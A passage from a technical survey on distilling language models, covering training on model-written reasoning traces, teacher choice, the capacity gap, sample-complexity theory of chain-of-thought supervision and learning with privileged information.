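If familiarity matters this much, flawed model-written reasoning might train a model better than correct human reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 attempted each training problem 64 times, and a program sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right. The researchers then built one dataset from solutions with right answers and another from those with wrong answers, with at most one solution per problem in each.

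The MATH datasets had 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 model solutions with right answers and 6,076 with wrong ones. The model made so few mistakes on GSM8K that each dataset had only 594 solutions, and each MBPP dataset had 354. Some students also trained on human solutions that the 27-billion-parameter model had paraphrased, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail. The table gives each student's highest test accuracy during training, in per cent.

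| Student and test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answers | Model solutions, wrong answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 19 | 22 | 23 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 56 | 52 | 53 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
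| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 70 | 70 | 69 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave better results than training on human-written ones in eight of the ten rows. The exceptions are Qwen on the two mathematics tests, where it scored 53 and 69 per cent before training and had little to gain from any of the data.

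Some of the other differences are fragile, because comparing each run's best score during training favours whichever run fluctuates most. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 15 per cent on MATH when trained on wrong answers and 17 per cent when trained on human solutions, which reverses the result from the best scores. The gap on GSM8K is much more secure, since Llama averaged 49 per cent with wrong answers and 25 per cent with human solutions.

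Part of the gain may also come from learning how to set out an answer, which a solution with an arithmetic slip can show as well as a correct one. The students were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Before training, Llama solved 4 per cent of the GSM8K problems when given only the question and 39 per cent when the prompt included four solved examples. Training on human solutions did no better than prompting with those four examples.

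A solution with a wrong answer can also contain mostly sound reasoning. One problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, if English and at least one of the two mathematics courses are compulsory. In one solution, the model split the problem correctly into three cases but miscounted the ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and so answered 15. In another, it counted the same case three times and reached the correct answer, 9, by luck. When the researchers read ten solutions of each kind, they found that four of those with right answers had badly flawed reasoning and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems.

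Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The dataset has no human solutions. Students trained on model solutions with right answers scored 34 to 38 per cent, compared with 16 to 21 per cent for those trained on model solutions with wrong answers.

The researchers also asked the large model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had right answers. Gemma 2B scored 18 per cent on MATH when the wrong solutions made up a quarter of its training data, about the same as when it was trained on human solutions. It scored 14 per cent when they made up half the data and 8 per cent when they made up all of it, compared with 12 per cent before training.

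This last result shows a limit of the familiarity hypothesis. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.59 on the thoroughly flawed solutions, 0.57 on those with right answers, and 0.86 on human solutions. The flawed solutions were about as familiar to the student as those with right answers, but training on them still made it worse. Familiar text seems to be easier to learn, regardless of its quality.

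The paraphrasing result is hard to interpret. Paraphrasing raised Gemma 9B's accuracy from 30 to 37 per cent, more than any other dataset did, yet it reduced perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase adds a closing line that gives the final answer in the format the prompt asks for, which the human original lacks. If that is typical, some of the improvement comes from format rather than style.

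The human solutions in both comparisons come from existing benchmarks, and many are terse. Experts who tried to write the best training solutions for a model might do considerably better.

### Does a stronger teacher write better training text?

If students learn most easily from text like their own, the most capable model may not be the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran the broadest test of this. They had eleven teacher models write reasoning traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's traces separately. The table shows seven of the teachers and four of the students, with accuracy in per cent averaged over four mathematics tests.

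| Teacher (parameters) | Teacher's own accuracy | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (30B) | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (120B) | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking (4B) | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B (32B) | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
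| Qwen3 8B (8B) | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |

A teacher with 4 billion parameters matched or beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for three of these students, and nearly matched it for the fourth. Across all 55 pairings, the average rank correlation with students' accuracy was 0.23 for the teacher's accuracy and 0.01 for its size, where 1 would mean the two rankings agree exactly. A teacher from the student's own model family isn't reliably better either, since the Llama student learned most from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1.

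All but one of the eleven teachers scored above 72 per cent, far higher than most of the students. So the results show that differences among strong teachers matter little, but not that a weak teacher would be good enough.

In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models, Guha and colleagues found the same pattern. Student models trained on QwQ-32B's traces beat those trained on DeepSeek-R1's by 1.9 points on programming and 2.6 on mathematics. But DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on a set of graduate-level science questions and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance-exam questions.

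The pattern extends beyond reasoning. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer 100,000 general instructions and trained five small base models on each set of answers. Within a family, the larger model was often the worse teacher. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate comparison using one student, training on GPT-4's answers produced an average score of 5.7 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for Gemma 2 9B's answers and 16.2 per cent for those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

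These scores call for more caution than accuracy on mathematics problems, because they measure how often a GPT model preferred the student's answer to a reference answer, and such judges may reward style. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its answers were short, but GPT-4 also came last on a version of the score that corrects for length.

### Are a model's own traces better still?

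A student is most familiar with its own traces. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of models that already reason at length. The student wrote traces for 1,000 problems. The researchers kept only as much of each trace as a related model without long reasoning needed to reach the answer, and trained the student on these shortened traces. In one test, they replaced the student's traces with DeepSeek-R1's.

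The student, Qwen3 4B Thinking, scored 73.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training. Its score fell to 50.0 after training on its own traces and to 43.3 after training on DeepSeek-R1's. On another competition, HMMT 2025, it scored 53.3 after training on its own traces and 26.7 after training on DeepSeek-R1's. Each test has only 30 questions, so the gap is two questions on AIME and eight on HMMT.

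The main experiment is more reliable because it averages 16 attempts per question. In that experiment, the same student scored 59.4 per cent on AIME when trained on its own shortened traces and 56.0 per cent when trained on a published set of DeepSeek-R1's traces. On HMMT it scored 32.7 and 30.8 per cent respectively. So the advantage of its own traces is probably real for this student, but much smaller than it appeared in the single test.

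Other students did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 per cent on AIME after training on them and 51.0 per cent after training on the shortened traces. Its developers had created it by distilling DeepSeek-R1, so those traces were probably similar to what it already produced. But the method also shortens traces, which may lower accuracy regardless of who wrote them. A later section covers selecting and filtering a model's own answers to improve it.

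### What makes a trace suitable?

Familiarity alone predicts the results only moderately well. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had a correlation of 0.49 with the student's final accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B, the traces from GPT-OSS 20B were the least familiar of those from six teachers, with a surprisal of 1.36, and gave the worst result, 42.7 per cent. But a student learns little from traces it could easily have written itself, and the most familiar ones, at 0.55, gave only 47.6 per cent, compared with 52.0 for traces at 0.65.

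Yang and colleagues therefore look for tokens that the student thinks unlikely but still ranks near the top of its list of possible next tokens. Their measure divides a token's rank by its surprisal, −ln p, and lower values are better. Consider three tokens:

- A token with a probability of 0.6 and rank 1 has a ratio of 2.0. It is familiar and teaches little.
- A token with a probability of 0.05 and rank 2 has a ratio of 0.7. It is surprising, but it was one of the student's leading alternatives.
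- A token with a probability of 0.05 and rank 15 has a ratio of 5.0. It doesn't fit the student's habits.

The researchers score a whole trace by dividing the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals. This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' accuracy, but the correlation fell to about 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Firmer support comes from a test in which the researchers used the ratio to choose one of 33 traces from the eleven teachers for each problem. Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.2 per cent after training on the chosen traces, compared with 46.4 after training on the most familiar trace for each problem and 45.7 after training on randomly chosen ones. Training on traces from the best single teacher gave 52.0.

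Perplexity can be low simply because a text is repetitive or follows a common template, even if the student would never answer in that style. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) instead measure familiarity with self-aligned perplexity, which is the perplexity of a candidate answer after the student has been shown one of its own answers to another question. Mistral scored 62.7 per cent on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers, compared with 59.2 per cent after training on Claude's direct ones. Self-aligned perplexity favoured the step-by-step answers, whereas ordinary perplexity favoured Claude's.

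Choosing among seven ways of generating answers, based on 50 examples of each, brought a modest overall benefit. Accuracy averaged 64.2 per cent over three students and 16 datasets, compared with an average of 63.0 per cent for all seven ways. Always using Claude's direct answers came within 0.7 points of this selection method. The choice mattered most where the student still had a lot to learn, meaning its accuracy rose substantially between 100 and 1,000 training examples.

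### The capacity gap

A teacher can also be too strong for its student. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for it by training students of different sizes on 7,500 MATH problems. They compared long traces from a reasoning model with short solutions from an ordinary model, both with 32 billion parameters. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters with one that had 3 billion. The figures for the Qwen2.5 students are average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests.

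| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short solutions, and larger ones learned better from long traces. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. The small teacher was clearly better only for the smallest student, and by 3 billion parameters the two teachers were equally good. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions brought the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9 per cent, higher than with either kind alone.

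The model size at which long traces begin to help varies. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, trained two Polish models on Polish traces and on versions that another model had lengthened to nearly four times as many tokens. The longer traces lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Polish reasoning problems from 37.4 to 30.9 per cent but raised the 11-billion-parameter model's from 67.1 to 70.1. The two models come from different families, and the larger one was already twice as accurate before training, so existing skill may matter more here than size.

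Busbridge and colleagues give the capacity gap a mathematical form. Their law predicts a student's loss on ordinary web text when it trains on a teacher's full probabilities. In words, it is

student's loss = teacher's loss + (difficulty of imitating this teacher × student's own limitations).

The student's own limitations shrink as it gets more parameters and training tokens. The teacher becomes harder to imitate as its loss falls further below the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the teacher's loss but widens the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. In an invented example, a better teacher has a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.40, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.35, so the student's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.55.

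In this law, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal. The gap between teacher and student is therefore a difference in ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. For a given amount of data, larger students learn best from stronger teachers. The law fitted the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, but it describes training on soft labels for web text, so it supports the findings on written reasoning traces only by analogy.

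It also explains why distillation loses its advantage once training tokens are plentiful, even if the teacher's computation isn't counted. Ordinary training then finds the best model of its size, while a distilled student matches that model only if its teacher happens to be the ideal one. Counting the computation for the teacher's predictions makes very large teachers unattractive. When the teacher's training is counted too, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, and extra computation is better used to train that teacher for longer. But as the first section noted, training a teacher for a single student takes more computation than it saves.

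### Copying style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the students improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that the training data didn't cover. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without most of its knowledge. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it in general.

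Later work on reasoning traces makes style and ability harder to separate. When Li and colleagues compared their students before and after training, the tokens whose ranks had changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Yet training on the same long traces also brought the largest student to 73.0 per cent. In a reasoning trace, "wait" often introduces a check or a change of approach, so a student that copies the habit may also start to catch its own mistakes.

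The habit is useful only to a student that knows enough to carry out the check. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 7 points lower when trained on long traces than when trained on short solutions. The gap was much smaller for a model of the same size that had already specialised in mathematics, and that model also gained more from the large teacher's solutions than the general model did. This suggests that the traces mainly teach a student to use the mathematics it already knows better.

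## How many examples do visible intermediate steps save?

A reasoning trace gives the student both the answer to a question and the intermediate results that lead to it. Some tasks are practically impossible to learn from answers alone but easy to learn when the training data includes those results.

### The parity of a hidden set of bits

In one learning task, a student sees random 32-bit strings, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in 16 of the 32 positions. The 16 positions are the same for every string, but the student isn't told which they are. The student has to learn to label new strings.

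There are about 600 million ways to choose the positions. Gradient descent improves a guess gradually, but here the answers give almost no indication of whether a guess is getting closer. A guess that contains 15 of the right positions and lacks only the last gives the right answer for half of the strings, because the missing bit is 1 half the time. A guess with no correct positions is right just as often.

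Suppose the teacher also writes down partial results, starting with the parity of the first two chosen bits, then of the next two, and so on, which makes eight results. It then combines these in pairs to get four, then two, and finally the answer. The first result depends on only two bits, and there are 496 possible pairs. The right pair predicts it every time, and any other pair only half the time. Every result after the first eight depends on two results the teacher has already written down. The student therefore has 15 easy problems to learn instead of one very hard one.

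Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple neural network trained with partial results can learn this task from a number of examples and training updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without partial results, the number of updates grows exponentially. They also trained a Transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It learned the task easily with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than 2 million training steps.

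During training the student sees correct earlier results, but in use it has to rely on the results it produces itself. Wies and colleagues show that its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its chances of error at each step. If each of the 15 steps has a one in a thousand chance of error, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 1.5 per cent.

The bare answers contain enough information to find the positions. Each string with its answer is a linear equation in 32 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Forty such equations almost always have a single solution, and a standard algebraic method finds it quickly. So the partial results help a learner that can't use this method, such as a network trained by gradient descent. The exponential bound for networks covers only gradient descent on the full data distribution, and variants with a specially designed starting point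 can learn parities efficiently. But Wies and colleagues also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some tasks are impossible for any algorithm to learn from answers alone in polynomial time, but a network can learn them with enough intermediate results.

### Does a longer trace require more examples?

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general setting. An unknown rule maps the text so far to the next token. Applying it T times produces a trace, and the last token is the answer. The rule is the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. The learner knows which class the rule belongs to and trains either on whole traces or on answers alone. In both cases, it is tested only on its final answers.

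A learner choosing from a larger class of rules needs more examples to rule out the wrong ones. For infinite classes, the usual measure of size is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. The table gives upper bounds on the number of examples needed, leaving out factors that depend on the required accuracy and confidence.

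| Class of rules | Answers only | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| N rules | log N | log N |
| VC dimension d | d × T | d × log T |

With whole traces of T tokens each, m examples show the learner what the rule did in mT situations. With answers alone, the learner has to allow for up to 2ᵀ different continuations of each question, if every token is 0 or 1. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of these counts, so it includes a factor of log T with whole traces and a factor of T with answers alone. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, these factors are about 10 and 1,000.

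The factor of T is a worst case. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate from none to linear, depending on the class. They also prove that the number needn't grow with T when the learner sees whole traces. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that even the stricter task of getting every token right takes no more examples than learning to predict a single token, although the method that achieves this is far too slow to use.

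A few months later, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) introduced a practical method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and chooses each token by majority vote. When tokens are binary, this reaches the best possible rate. For traces of 1,000 tokens and a 1 per cent chance of failure, 18 predictors are enough. A single predictor would have to be right at all 1,000 steps, but the vote only requires most predictors to be right at each step, so different ones can fail at different steps. The group can then act as a teacher by labelling new prompts for a single student, which needs no further traces from the original source.

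The parity task belongs in the first row of the table, where traces save no examples, because it has a finite number of possible rules. In such cases the benefit is computational, since whole traces split the search for a rule into separate next-token problems, which are often easy. Joshi and colleagues give the example of rules that add up weighted recent bits and compare the total with a threshold. Linear programming finds such a rule quickly from traces, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone. They consider this computational gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

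### How well does a trace separate competing rules?

These bounds depend on the length of a trace but not on what it contains. The same three researchers had earlier proposed a measure of its content. In *CoT Information* (2025), Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty compare the true rule h* with an alternative h by asking how often the two would look identical:

I(h*, h) = −ln P(same trace and same answer on a random question).

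The information in the traces at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest value of this quantity among all alternatives that answer more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly. If there are N possible rules, then

m = [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / I(ε)

examples are enough to bring the error down to ε with probability 1 − δ. With answers alone, the denominator is just ε. The proof is short. A bad alternative matches all m examples with probability at most exp[−m × I(ε)], and multiplying by N bounds the chance that any bad alternative survives.

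Suppose there are a million possible rules, and the learner should be at least 99 per cent accurate with 95 per cent probability. With answers alone, the formula gives about 1,700 examples. If every bad rule also produces a different trace on at least half of all questions, I(ε) is at least 0.69 and 25 examples are enough.

Intermediate steps therefore save many examples when wrong rules usually reach the right answer through visibly different steps. They save none when the trace is unrelated to the answer, as when a teacher adds remarks on another subject, or when answers alone distinguish the rules just as well. With parity, for example, any wrong set of positions gives the wrong answer on half of all strings, and a set with one position slightly misplaced produces a different trace on the same half. By this measure too, the partial results reduce computation but not the number of examples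 needed.

In simulations, the measure predicted the saving well. One task was to learn a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads a string and then accepts or rejects it. The trace listed the states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one trace would be worth about 600 answers, and the simulated learners needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples. Traces of longer strings were worth more because they contained more of the machine's transitions. In another task, each new bit depended on the previous eight, and the trace contained 16 steps. The predicted saving was a factor of 6, and the observed saving was about 5.

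All this assumes that the student can reproduce the teacher's traces. If it can fit the answers but not the traces, training on traces may teach it nothing, and training on answers alone would work better. This may partly explain why the small students in the previous section did worse with long traces than with short solutions.

Longer traces can also replace additional problems. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, study a student that learns to solve linear regression problems by copying successive estimates of the unknown weights. In the limit of very large problems with plenty of data in each, the student learns the exact procedure once

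number of problems × (steps per trace − 1) > number of weights.

With 96 weights, this takes more than 96 problems with two-step traces, but only 25 with five-step traces. The student can then continue correctly for more steps than it saw in training. If each problem contains little data, the threshold is higher, and adding traces can at first make long reasoning worse because the half-trained student's errors grow with each step.

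### Experiments with language models

An early test came from Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, write a short explanation for each training question, and trained a student with 220 million parameters. The student learned two tasks, giving the label and writing the explanation, with the combined loss

L = L(label) + λ L(explanation).

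When used, the student outputs only the label, so any improvement must come from training and not from writing out reasoning before it answers. The table shows how much of each human-labelled dataset the student needed to outperform a model trained the ordinary way on the full dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Share of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 12.5% |
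| ANLI | The same, with harder examples | 25% |
| CQA | Common-sense questions | 75% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 80% |

Some of this saving may come from PaLM's knowledge, since the student trained in the ordinary way saw only human labels. A second comparison removed most of that difference by giving both students PaLM's labels. The explanations still improved results on all four datasets.

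More recent comparisons mostly measure accuracy after training on the same questions, so they show that steps help but not how many examples the steps save. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 33.0 per cent accuracy on an enlarged set of school-level word problems after training on answers alone, and 60.2 per cent after training on written steps. A third version, which could carry out extra internal steps before answering but had no targets for them, reached only 33.8 per cent. So extra computation before the answer can't explain the gain unless the student also learns how to use it.

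In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained two models to answer questions from documents that may contradict each other, and to refuse when the evidence is insufficient. Both training sets used the same 862 examples, but the one with traces had 3 to 6 per cent more data. When the prompt contained only brief instructions, training on traces gave better results on every measure. The biggest difference was in how often a refusal was justified. But each trace also contained a verdict on every document, about seven per question, and a label for the type of conflict, so an example with a trace supplied many more labels than one without. The researchers have not tested whether those labels would help as much outside a trace.

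Written reasoning doesn't always help. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026), student models learned to answer questions by calling software tools. They did better when the training targets included only the tool calls and final answers, not the reasoning text. But the tool calls are also intermediate steps, and the students could already reason. The result is evidence against training students to copy the reasoning text, but not against showing them intermediate steps.

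### Can't people write the steps?

Humans can write intermediate steps too, and nothing in the theory depends on who wrote them. The human solutions to mathematics problems in the previous section also contained steps, and the model-written solutions gave better results partly because they were more familiar to the student. A trace is more useful than a bare answer because of its steps, which a machine teacher can produce more cheaply and often more completely and consistently.

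The clearest difference between human and model-written explanations is cost. Hsieh and colleagues describe human explanations as expensive, whereas PaLM could generate explanations for thousands of answers with only a few examples in its prompt.

Showing every step matters because people skip the ones that seem obvious to them. If the teacher in the parity task gave results for four bits at a time instead of two, the student would have to search 35,960 possible first groups instead of 496. A student that already knows the elementary steps can fill such gaps, which may be why cutting out the middle of each trace did no harm in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues.

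Consistency matters because the bounds assume that a single rule produced all the traces. If one person solves equations by factoring and another by completing the square, no single rule reproduces both unless something in the question shows which method to use. One model with a fixed prompt will probably vary less than a group of annotators, although it can also switch methods between attempts.

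### Steps written after the answer

The reasoning steps a student trains on need not be the ones that produced the teacher's answer. *TraceForge* (2026) trained students on programming answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, paired with reasoning that a different model wrote to accompany each answer. Students trained on the same answers solved 59 per cent of the problems in HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, when one model wrote the reasoning and 4 per cent when another did. In a related comparison, replacing a teacher's own reasoning with a reconstructed version raised the score by 3.7 points.

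Visible steps can help the student even if the teacher didn't follow them. A parity teacher could copy the answer from a key and fill in the partial results afterwards, and the student would learn just as well. The student's success is therefore no evidence that the trace describes how the teacher reached its answer. The student needs steps that it can carry out and that lead from the question to the answer. A trace that justifies an answer without working it out is much less useful. If a teacher already knows that 17 × 24 is 408 and writes "multiplying the two numbers gives 408", the student still has to learn the whole multiplication in one step.

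The theory explains less well why traces with wrong answers work. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that these traces remain competitive as training data on five mathematics tests, even with a teacher from a different model family. This agrees with the results of Chandra and colleagues. The bounds for exact learning assume correct traces and a learner that starts with no preference among the possible rules. A pretrained language model has already learned much of the mathematics, so the savings in the simulations are a poor guide to how many examples traces will save when training one.

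## What happens when the teacher knows something the student will never see?

In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed "learning using privileged information," in which each training example has an input x, a label y, and extra information x* that is available only during training. The input might be a biopsy image, the label whether the tissue is cancerous, and the extra information an oncologist's written report on the image. The trained model has to classify new images without a report.

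### From 1/√n to 1/n

Privileged information could do more than save a fixed share of the examples, because it might change how quickly the error falls as examples are added. For a class of rules with VC dimension d, a standard bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Ignoring constants, it is

error on new inputs ≤ error on the training examples + [(d + ln(1/δ))/n]^α,

where n is the number of examples. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes, α is 1. In difficult cases where every rule makes some, α is ½. The last term then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and it takes 1,000,000 examples to reach the accuracy that 1,000 would otherwise give.

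The rates differ because a single mistake rules out a candidate rule when a perfect rule exists. A rule that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs makes its first mistake after about 100 examples, and one that is wrong on 0.1 per cent after about 1,000. If even the best rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a mistake doesn't rule out a candidate, so the learner has to compare error rates. Estimating a 10 per cent error rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 examples, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes 90,000.

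Vapnik and Vashist worked with support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes and let some training examples fall too close to it or on the wrong side. The amount by which an example does so is its slack. If a teacher told the learner how much slack the best boundary needs for each example, the learner could rule out any boundary that exceeded this amount on even one example, which would restore the 1/n rate. No teacher can state such numbers, so Vapnik and Vashist use a second function to estimate them from the privileged information. This helps if that function is much simpler than the boundary. For example, an oncologist's report might say that a case is atypical when this is hard to tell from the image.

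Wang (2019), in *Everything old is new again*, pointed out that it was still unclear when the faster rate holds in general, and derived conditions under which it holds for linear predictors. In ordinary distillation, where teacher and student see the same inputs, the student can get within 10⁻⁶ of the best student's loss at the fast rate even if that best loss is around 10⁻³, rather than around 10⁻⁶ as before. For privileged information, Wang also assumes that a good predictor based on x* can be turned into a good predictor based on x. Many of the problems with informed teachers arise when this isn't possible.

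### Privileged information as distillation

*Unifying distillation and privileged information*, by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, combines the two ideas in a procedure called generalized distillation. A teacher learns to predict the labels from x*, then produces a soft label for every training example. The student learns to predict both the soft labels and the original hard labels from x alone. If x* is the same as x and the teacher is the more flexible model, this is ordinary distillation. In Vapnik's case the teacher can be the simpler model, because x* makes its task easy.

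Their argument for a gain adds the teacher's error to the student's disagreement with the teacher. The teacher's error shrinks as 1/n because its task is easy, and the disagreement shrinks faster than 1/√n because soft labels contain more information than hard ones. The total can then fall faster than the error of a student that learns alone. But they assume these rates without proving them, and the total also includes a fixed error for whatever part of the teacher's behaviour the student can't reproduce.

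Four simulations with 200 training examples and 50 input features show when the method works. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The inputs without the noise that the student's inputs contain | 90 | 68 | 70 |
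| Only the three features that matter, the same three for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Only the three features that matter, a different three for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

In the first and third cases, the teacher's labels help the student find a rule it can apply on its own. In the second, the student will still receive noisy inputs when it is used, and the teacher's labels contain no information about the noise. In the fourth, the student cannot tell which three features matter for a new example. The teacher is about equally accurate in the first and fourth cases, so a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the student can learn from it.

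The benefit also depends on the amount of data. When the student saw handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and the teacher saw them at full size, distillation helped with 300 or 500 training images, but less as the number grew. On noisy colour photographs, a teacher that saw clean versions helped when it labelled all 50,000 images, but not when it labelled only the 300 that already had labels. Part of the benefit attributed to privileged information can therefore come from having more labelled inputs.

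### A case with a proof

Measurements taken between a prediction and its outcome are a common kind of privileged information. A doctor might want to predict a patient's cognitive function four years from now. The records of earlier patients include check-ups after one, two and three years, but a new patient has only today's measurements.

Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, fit a separate linear regression for each step, from today to the first check-up, from the first to the second, and so on, and then chain them together. They prove that

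error with the check-ups = error without them − E[Var(direct estimate | chained estimate)],

where both errors are mean squared errors in the estimated coefficients and the direct estimate comes from ordinary regression of the outcome on today's measurements. A variance can't be negative, so on average the check-ups never make the estimate worse.

Suppose there is one measurement and one check-up. Today's measurement has a variance of 1, and each step passes the value on unchanged except for added random noise, also with a variance of 1. The variance of the direct estimate is then about 2/n, and that of the chained estimate is about 1.5/n, so an estimate from 300 patients that uses the check-up is as precise as one from 400 that doesn't. This saving is useful, but it doesn't change the rate at which the error shrinks as n grows, and it is far smaller than the gain from improving that rate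 from 1/√n to 1/n. If either step has no noise, there is no saving.

The proof assumes that each measurement depends only on the one before it, that the relationships are linear, and that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Real data meet these conditions only roughly. The method improved predictions for Alzheimer's disease and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It also improved six-hour forecasts of air pollution in most of the five Chinese cities tested. But it did consistently worse than ordinary regression in a 24-hour forecast, probably because small errors in the learned steps add up over a longer chain.

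When a linear student is distilled from the chained model, its coefficients are a weighted average of the direct and chained estimates. The student is never better than its teacher when the conditions hold, but if they fail, the average can be better than either estimate, as it was for a 12-hour forecast.

### The imitation gap

An informed teacher can do more harm when the student has to act than when it has to predict an outcome, as in the examples so far.

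Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the student can pay 1 to look through a window before choosing. The teacher knows where the prize is and opens the correct door at once. The student can't tell the two cases apart, so if it minimises cross-entropy on the teacher's choices, it learns to open each door with probability 0.5. It wins 5 on average, whereas it would net 9 by looking first. More demonstrations would not teach it to look, because the teacher never does.

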